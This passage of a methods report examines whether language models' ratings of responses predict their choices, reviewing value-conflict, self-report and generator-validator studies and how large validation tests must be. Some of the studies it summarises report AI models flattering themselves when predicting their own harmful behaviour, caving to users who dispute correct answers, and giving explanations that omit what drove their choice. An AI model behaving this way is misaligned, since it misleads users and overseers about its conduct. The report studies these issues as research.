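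Other direct tests used responses that the researchers hadn't selected for conflict, except Marks and Vollberg's, which used sums of money. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* probably includes some conflicts between qualities such as clarity and completeness. But its rating prompt lists four qualities to consider, while its choice prompt asks only which response is better. This difference in instructions could lead a judge to weigh the qualities differently when rating and when choosing.

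No published study appears to compare matched conflict and control pairs using standalone ratings and choices from the same model. Most of the evidence comes from related studies in which a model ranks abstract values or agrees with general statements, then chooses an action in a specific situation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) likewise notes that research on models' values has mostly covered overall value profiles, stability across prompts and broad gaps between statements and choices. Economists call what someone says they prefer a *stated preference* and what their choices imply a *revealed preference*.

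Related studies can show that a model's general statements predict its choices poorly. The model never rates the actual responses in those studies, so they can't show that such ratings would be equally poor predictors.

### Ranking values and choosing in dilemmas

*Mind the Gap*, by Pranav Mahajan, Ihor Kendiukhov and colleagues (January 2026), is the broadest study of how the answer options affect the gap between stated and revealed preferences. It tested 24 models on 16 values that earlier researchers had compiled from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The values include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity.

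To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models compare every pair of values in the abstract, in both orders and with five wordings. A typical question was which value should generally take priority when the two are in tension. The researchers then ranked the values by how often the models chose each one. The stated preferences therefore come from choices between values, not ratings on a scale.

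To measure revealed preferences, the researchers had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Each action had a list of values that supported it. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's values, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn these wins into a second ranking. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

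In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The table shows how this affected the correlation between each model's two rankings. The last column shows whether more capable models had higher correlations, based on 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation between rankings | Relationship with capability |
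|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers about abstract values raised the correlation from about 0.2 (95% interval roughly −0.3 to 0.6) to about 0.7 (roughly 0.3 to 0.9). The intervals are wide because there were only 16 values. The rise is more convincing because it appeared across many models.

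Every model gave neutral answers at least 48% of the time when asked about abstract values, and Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends". In the dilemmas, versions of a Mistral 8B model gave neutral answers almost every time, while Llama models usually still picked an action.

The researchers dropped all neutral answers before ranking the values, arguing that keeping them would create too many ties for a useful ranking. But dropping them raises the correlation partly by removing the hardest comparisons, much as leaving out tied ratings improves directional agreement. A correlation of 0.7 describes only how well the model's firm priorities match its choices, so it doesn't show that the model's statements would predict its choice between two values when it had answered "depends".

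Dropping neutral answers also leaves less data. Each value is compared with 15 others in two orders and five wordings, which gives 150 abstract comparisons per value. If a model is neutral 90% of the time, about 15 of these remain for each value, and some values may have only a handful. The near-zero correlations in the bottom row of the table could reflect rankings built from very few answers, so they are weak evidence that those models contradict themselves. The researchers call the correlation unreliable in this condition and left models with more than 99% neutral answers out of the comparison.

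A useful check would be to recalculate the forced ranking using only the comparisons the model decided when it could answer neutrally. If the correlation rose to the same level, the improvement would come from dropping hard comparisons. If it didn't, the extra options must also have changed the model's answers. Any ranking also assumes that one ordering fits the choices, which isn't always true of choices between moral principles.

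The researchers tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking in its system prompt and telling it to always follow the higher-ranked value. This helped a few small models but lowered the correlation for many others, including the Claude models. One possible reason is that a model must judge which values an action serves to follow a ranking, and those judgments may not have matched the study's labels.

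*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) used ratings instead of abstract choices. Ten models responded to short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities, and then answered questions about concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, their priorities shifted from broad concerns about the outside world towards established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. A model that approved of a value when nothing conflicted with it didn't necessarily prioritize that value in a conflict.

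### General principles and specific cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured how much a model's support for a principle changes in a specific situation. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions that changed one factor at a time, such as the probability of an outcome or the role of the person deciding. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often the model favoured a principle, then measured how often its choices in the concrete versions followed the same principle.

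The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Kind of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 24 | 42 |
| Risk | 47 | 26 |
| Equality and fairness | 20 | 25 |
| Reciprocity | 62 | 29 |
| Other | 32 | 63 |
| **All 23 questions** | **37** | **36** |

The study also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it from these results because the model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the prompts asked it to choose one of two options. It did take sides in concrete situations.

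A model's support for a principle can change by 37 points without the model switching principles. If support falls from 95% to 58%, for example, the model still favours the same one. The size of the change also depends on the situations the researchers wrote, and 23 questions are too few to represent a model's values in general.

Gu and colleagues also report KL divergence, which measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. By this measure, GPT-4.1 changed more than Gemini (0.70 compared with 0.42), which they interpret as a deeper change in its internal reasoning. However, KL divergence and the percentage-point changes are both calculated from the same answer frequencies, so neither measures internal reasoning. At least one reported divergence is wrong, because it is 0.000 for a question about risk on which Gemini's support changed by 31 points, and a divergence of zero is only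 possible if nothing changed. The percentage-point changes are easier to interpret.

### Self-reported tendencies and actual advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It tested whether the advice 25 models give matches their own descriptions of it, covering empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

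The researchers rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as claims about advice. For example, a statement about trying to see things from another person's side when upset became a recommendation to do so. The models rated their agreement with 155 such statements on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model then turned each statement into realistic requests for advice with two possible actions, one supporting the statement and one opposing it. Three people checked every scenario, which left 2,262. Ten other people said which action they preferred.

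Each model answered every scenario 20 times, for a total of more than a million replies across all models. The models wrote their own replies of up to two sentences, but the prompt told them to recommend exactly one action. Without this instruction, most models tended to say that either option could be right. Gemini 3 Flash then identified which action each reply recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' labels on all 100 replies they checked.

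To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed. If nearly everyone prefers one action, a model may recommend it because the situation clearly calls for it, regardless of the model's general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, when the model agreed more strongly with a statement, its advice didn't reliably follow that statement more often, and for some traits it did so less often.

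The impulsiveness result is the easiest to overstate, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply any particular share of impulsive recommendations. That share depends on how attractive the scenarios make the impulsive action. There is better evidence that self-reports are poor predictors, since they also fail to predict differences between models and between statements. But if all the models give similar self-reports, those reports vary too little to predict much. The researchers show these relationships in graphs and conclude that self-reports are poor predictors, but they don't give a correlation for each trait.

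Random variation in the advice doesn't explain the mismatch. Even when people were evenly split, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its 20 replies on average. A better predictor could therefore have matched the advice much more closely than the self-reports did.

### Inconsistency or attention to detail

A gap between a model's general statements and its specific choices may mean that the model is inconsistent, or that it responded sensibly to details the general question left out. Examples from Gu and colleagues support both readings.

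GPT-4.1's stated principle was that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. The study counts the second choice as a deviation from the stated principle. But accepting one death to save five doesn't imply accepting two, so the choices could follow a consistent rule that requires a larger benefit to justify two deaths.

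GPT-4.1's choices in another example are harder to defend. It played an attractive person earning $80,000 a year and chose between a very attractive partner earning $70,000 and an average-looking one earning $90,000. It chose the more attractive partner when the character was named Peter, but the higher earner when the character was named Kate. When the researchers asked why, its explanation was that Kate might want someone compatible, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. The model may have been predicting what men and women typically choose, but its explanation didn't mention gender.

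In another case from the study of advice, a user had five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told them to book it, but everyone who judged the scenario preferred to wait. Like all the other models, Grok 4 had rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Missing details don't easily explain the mismatch between its rating and its advice, because the details of this situation made caution more appropriate.

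A researcher can test the two readings by changing one detail at a time. If a model's choice changes with the number of people at risk, it may be responding to something relevant. If it changes with a name that shouldn't matter, inconsistency is more likely. The researcher can also add the missing detail to the general question. If GPT-4.1 then says that sacrificing two people to save five is wrong, its choice in the car matches its principles.

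A model that changes its choice after learning new details about a dilemma isn't necessarily inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues added a bad outcome to the action a model had chosen and a good outcome to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas and Qwen2 7B in 31.9%. The researchers interpret steadiness as a commitment to moral rules over consequences, though a model that ignores new information about harm isn't necessarily more principled.

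Gu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context may help in changing situations but could be a problem in legal judgments, where similar cases need similar outcomes. A direct test of whether ratings predict choices removes most of the ambiguity about the role of context. If a model is given the full situation when it rates each reply and still chooses the lower-rated one, a missing detail about the situation can't be the reason.

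## Establishing that ratings can stand in for choices

Suppose a developer finds that a model's ratings predicted 75% of its choices on 200 pairs, and decides to collect only ratings from now on. The developer is assuming that ratings will predict choices as well on new prompts, on revised responses, and perhaps on responses the model writes itself, but agreement on the original pairs doesn't show that they will.

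### Validity without a correct answer

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what a cleaner river is worth, because they have no market price to check the answers against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the economists' methods to language models. *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree. *Criterion validity* means that a measure agrees with something closer to the truth, such as what people actually pay. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether its answers match its actions.

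Agreement between a model's ratings and its pairwise choices can be evidence of criterion validity or convergent validity, depending on what the developer wants to use the ratings for. If the developer wants to replace a judge's comparisons with its ratings, the comparisons are the criterion. If the developer wants to know which reply the model would send to a user, the comparisons are only another way to measure this, and their agreement with the ratings is evidence of convergent validity.

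Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes by $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. There is no correct vote, but support should fall as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended voting yes at $3,000, while GPT-5.6 Terra did 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini did 87% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes at every price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy covered a distant river basin, but recommended voting yes at almost any price when it covered the household's own basin.

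The researchers also asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should accept. For a household earning $100,000, Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. Yet it voted yes at $3,000 for a household earning $75,000, so its stated maximums predicted its votes badly. The votes may be unreliable, because the prompt always listed "No" first and a bias linked to the order or wording could have produced a yes at every price. The stated maximums were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 when the researchers let Haiku 4.5 reason before answering.

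The two newest models passed every test of whether their votes changed in the expected direction. They did worse on convergent validity, because their votes implied values about four times people's for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. The researchers didn't ask these two models for a maximum tax, so this result shows that the models differ from people, not that a model's own numbers conflict with its votes. The study couldn't assess criterion validity because the models never paid anything.

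### Four tests

The tests in this table get harder from top to bottom.

| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings predict choices on new prompts | The relationship extends beyond the original pairs | The original result was partly luck, or holds only for similar prompts |
| They improve on predictions from length, position and topic | The ratings add information about the choice | Something cheaper predicts the choices as well |
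| Revising a response changes its rating and the choice together | Ratings can guide revisions | The ratings miss what affects choices, or respond to things that don't |
| The ratings predict which replies the model writes | Ratings are informative about the model's own writing | Ratings may replace a judge's comparisons, but not samples of its writing |

Someone who only wants to rank finished drafts can stop after comparing the ratings with simple predictors. A developer using ratings to improve responses also needs the revision test, and a researcher describing how a model behaves needs the test on the model's own writing.

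### Predicting choices on new prompts

The researcher should fix the slope, the cut-off for ties and any value weights before looking at the new choices. The new pairs also need new prompts, because if a response appears in both the old and new pairs, part of the apparent success may come from features of that response.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* shows how predictable choices can be in a simple setting. Four models, each with reasoning on and off, chose between two options with four attributes, such as drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. For each kind of decision and each model setting, the researchers estimated attribute weights from 400 problems and used them to predict choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for weighting all attributes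 equally and 63.4% for counting the attributes on which each option was better.

The models' inconsistency limits how much higher the figure could go. When a model answered the same problem twice, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, its two replies matched 73% of the time. Predictions that ignore the order could therefore be right at most about 84% of the time, so the fitted weights came close to the best possible result.

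Those predictions came from the attribute levels in the prompt, not from the model's ratings. The study also used what it calls a score-based judge, but this judge never scored a whole option, either alone or beside its competitor. The same model saw both options in a new conversation and gave each attribute a score from 0 to 1 for how decisive the difference was. The researchers then added up the scores favoring each option. For example, if drug A is safer (0.9) and drug B is more effective (0.6) and more durable (0.2), A wins by 0.9 to 0.8.

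The judge's headline result of 76.7% is how often its scores favoured the same option as the fitted weights, not how often they predicted the model's choices. The weights mispredicted 19.6% of those choices, so the scores could have matched anywhere from 57% to 96% of them. The study is good evidence that choices can follow stable weights on new problems, but it doesn't test whether standalone ratings predict choices.

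### Improving on length, position and topic

To find out whether ratings add anything, a researcher can add length to the earlier regression of choice on rating gap, fit it with and without the rating gap, and compare the accuracy of the two versions on new pairs:

log-odds of choosing the first response = position effect + length weight × difference in length + slope × rating gap

If both versions are right 70% of the time, the ratings add nothing useful, even if they would be 65% accurate alone.

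Topic can affect a choice only by changing how much other features matter, because both responses in a pair have the same topic. For example, a model might choose the longer reply to a technical question and the shorter one to a greeting, or favour honesty over kindness mainly in medical questions. Both versions should therefore let the weights of length and of each value vary by topic.

An association can be statistically reliable and still predict choices poorly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analysed ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to AI responses. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for other features. The standard error was 0.31, so the association was almost certainly not chance. But the weights for length and 11 other features together predicted later preferences with only the 54.8%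 accuracy mentioned earlier. That is 12 standard errors above 50% across 17,908 pairs, but only about one more correct prediction in every 20 pairs than a coin toss would give.

One reason is that the effect of length was small compared with everything else that affected the ratings. In a typical conversation, the best and worst first responses were 52 points apart. Both responses in each later pair also came from the same model, so they probably differed less than first responses from different models.

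The study also shows why the comparison needs a strong baseline. For first responses in new conversations, the researchers predicted preferences with 65.8% accuracy from each response's text features, the model that wrote it, and its position. The most useful personal information about the raters added only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible statistical model with no personal information added 1.11. Likewise, ratings aren't worth collecting if they raise accuracy by a point but a better use of length would do the same.

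These results come from people, so the size of the length effect may not carry over to a language model's choices.

### Another model as a baseline

A model's ratings may predict its choices because most models agree about what makes a response good. A researcher can check this by having a second model rate the same responses. If the second model's ratings predict the first model's choices as well as the first model's own ratings do, ratings can still stand in for choices, but the first model's ratings aren't evidence that its preferences differ from those of other models.

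In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used similar comparisons to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations and tested nine models, which they counted as 12 because they tested three both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a user disputed the model's correct answers to exam questions, and they measured how often the model gave in on each subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour.

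| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Predictions improved when the model saw the items, but not when it was asked about itself instead of AI agents in general. Noise in the measured behaviour can't explain the weak self-predictions, because even with the exact items, the typical self-prediction achieved only 27% of the correlation that the noise allowed.

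After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could reflect a general understanding of the items that the other models' behaviour didn't capture. Self-predictions based on a description added nothing measurable.

Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when working from a description and 9 points when given the exact items.

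Predicting how often something will happen is a different task from rating an existing reply, so the study leaves open whether ratings of responses contain information about the particular model. Still, it makes the second model's ratings a sensible baseline, particularly when a researcher wants to draw conclusions about one model's values.

### Revising a response to change its rating

Ratings can predict choices on new prompts and still mislead someone who uses them to improve responses. For example, a model might rate longer replies higher and also tend to choose them. Length would then affect both ratings and choices, and could explain all of the agreement between them. If a writer makes a reply kinder without making it longer, its rating may rise while the model's choice stays the same.

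The revision test measures whether changing a response's rating changes how often the model chooses it. The researcher revises one response, has the model rate the new version alone, and then has it choose between the new version and the same competitor. If the slope is 1, meaning that each rating point adds 1 to the log-odds of being chosen, and the model chose the original response 40% of the time, it should choose a revision rated one point higher 64% of the time.

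Length could be a shared cause in this experiment too, because adding a kind sentence also makes the reply longer, which may raise both its rating and how often the model chooses it. To control for length, a second revision adds an equally long sentence unrelated to kindness. If only the kind sentence raises the rating and the choice rate, length isn't the explanation.

A successful test shows that the same change to the text affects both the model's ratings and its choices, which is what a developer needs to know before using ratings to guide revisions. The ratings don't cause the choices, because the model rates and chooses in separate conversations.

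In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran a similar experiment on choices. Open models picked an answer from several candidates with short profiles, then named a candidate they had rejected and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked again.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to identify which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. The sentence was false, but the test only required it to supply the missing information. The model kept its original answer when the added sentence was about Chilean football, or when either sentence was added to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

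The table shows the results for each group of three models. Each figure is the number of items in which only one of the two edits led the model to choose the edited candidate.

| Models and candidates | Missing fact only | Irrelevant sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Original three models, four candidates | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four candidates | 10 | 6 |
| Original three models, six candidates | 32 | 15 |

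Only the top row was statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. Its odds ratio is large, at 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26), but supplying the missing fact changed the result for only about 5 percentage points more of the roughly 380 items than the irrelevant sentence did.

Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to detect the effect of adding the fact to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned, but that effect wasn't significant with four candidates and the original models. The study's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence. With six candidates, the same sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi put it in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's (36 items against 9), so which profile is edited can matter regardless of what is added.

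The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in fluency and in how often they named another candidate (28% of relevant sentences, compared with 4% of irrelevant ones). The main result was stronger among items where neither sentence named another candidate, but was no longer significant among items where the two sentences were closest in fluency.

Rastogi collected no ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a repair changes the rating and the choice together. It does show why a revision test needs a control edit to the same response, with similar length and fluency. It also shows why software that reads replies needs checking. In 17% of the replies that could be checked, an early version of the experiment's software mistook a candidate the model had rejected for its choice. Those errors would have raised the number of significant comparisons from four to six.

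*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* gives further evidence that a model's explanation can leave out what affects its choice. In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one identified by the fitted weights. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. A researcher deciding what to revise should therefore use the model's past choices, as well as its explanation, to estimate which attributes affect its choice.

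### Replies the model writes itself

A model may choose one finished reply over another but write something different when given no options. Research on this problem started with factual answers. *Generator-validator consistency* is the extent to which a model's judgements of answers match the answers it produces. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

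To test whether models' verdicts are consistent with their own answers, Li and colleagues asked in some tasks for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, then checked whether the model's later verdict matched the request. A model therefore couldn't score 100% by calling every answer correct. In other tasks, the model chose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order. On average, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B 59.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are old, and the results depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 scored 95% on factual questions but only 52% on deciding which of two conflicting instructions a text followed.

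Checking only the answer a model produces leaves out the alternatives it could have produced, so *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores for every candidate answer: how likely the model was to write it, and how strongly the model endorsed it when asked. For example, Gemma-2-2B agreed that a poodle is a mammal but was unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The paper's training method raised the correlation between the two scores by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

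Higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean better answers. On a synonym task, the same training raised Gemma's correlation from 58 to 77, but the accuracy of using its writing probabilities to separate suitable synonyms from unsuitable ones fell from 78% to 51%. A test of ratings should therefore measure the quality of the written replies as well as their agreement with the ratings.

The two scores may also differ because valid answers compete with one another, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. If a question asks for a noble gas, a good judge should accept any of the seven. But the probabilities of writing each answer can't add up to more than 100%, and a model will write "helium" much more often than "oganesson".

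Their correction compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one:

adjusted score = log(probability when asked for a correct answer) − log(probability when asked for an incorrect answer)

If an answer is rare only because the word is rare, both probabilities are low, and subtracting one from the other mostly cancels the effect of the word's rarity. The probabilities below are made up to show how this works.

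| Answer to "Name a noble gas" | Asked for a correct answer | Asked for an incorrect answer | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 30% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Oganesson | 0.3% | 0.01% | 3.4 |
| Oxygen | 0.6% | 12% | −3.0 |

Oxygen is twice as likely as oganesson in the first column of probabilities, although oxygen is not a noble gas. The adjusted scores put both noble gases well above it. The researchers consider an idealised model that only writes answers it believes fit the request. They prove that the adjusted score then equals the log-odds of endorsing an answer, apart from a term that depends on how often the model would pick that answer among other suitable ones. They assume this term is the same for correct and incorrect requests, so it cancels out. Real models won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but training on adjusted scores still raised the correlation with the model's endorsements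 by up to 27 points more than the best earlier method.

The same competition affects ratings of ordinary replies. A model may rate two versions of the same advice equally but almost never write one of them, because its wording is unusual. So a low probability of writing a reply is not evidence that the reply's rating is wrong.

For value conflicts, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by counting types of reply instead of exact wordings:

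1. Have the model write 20 replies to each prompt.
2. Label each reply by the value it favours, such as honesty or kindness, without looking at the ratings.
3. Have the model rate several replies of each type alone, in new conversations. If it never writes one type, ask for examples explicitly.
4. Check whether the type with the higher average rating is also the one the model writes more often.

Grouping replies by the value they favor counts different wordings of an honest reply together, so the comparison is between honesty and kindness. Replies that are both honest and kind need a separate category, because a model that writes its own reply can often avoid the conflict. If most replies fall into that category, a forced choice between honesty and kindness poorly predicts what the model will write.

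### How many pairs the tests need

Suppose a study wants to show that directional agreement is better than chance. If the true figure is 60%, it needs about 194 independent pairs for an 80% probability of detecting the difference from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation is:

pairs needed = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% probability of detection. The number of pairs needed depends strongly on how far the true agreement is from 50%.

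| True directional agreement | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Only pairs in which neither the ratings nor the choices tie count towards these totals. In the constructed set of 100 pairs used earlier to calculate agreement, 54 qualified. At that rate, a study would need about 360 pairs to end up with 194 usable ones. With only 200 pairs, it would have 108 usable ones and would detect 60% agreement about 55% of the time.

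The earlier correction for pairs that share a prompt also applies to pairs that share a scenario. With ten pairs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the required number of pairs rises from 194 to 543. With three pairs per scenario and the same correlation, it rises to 272.

Comparing ratings with a simple predictor can require a larger sample than comparing them with chance. Suppose adding the ratings corrects the prediction for 12% of pairs but makes it wrong for 7%, a net gain of 5 percentage points. Detecting this gain takes about 600 independent pairs, because the other 81% don't help distinguish the two sets of predictions. The same problem affects revision tests, where most edits leave the choice unchanged. One of Rastogi's follow-up checks had nine informative pairs but needed roughly 728 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

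Ratings that beat chance may also be too inaccurate to replace choices. At 60% directional agreement, the model chooses the response it rated lower in two pairs out of five. A developer should decide before testing how much agreement the task requires, then test whether the ratings exceed that threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the true agreement is 85%, showing that the ratings exceed it takes about 470 independent pairs.
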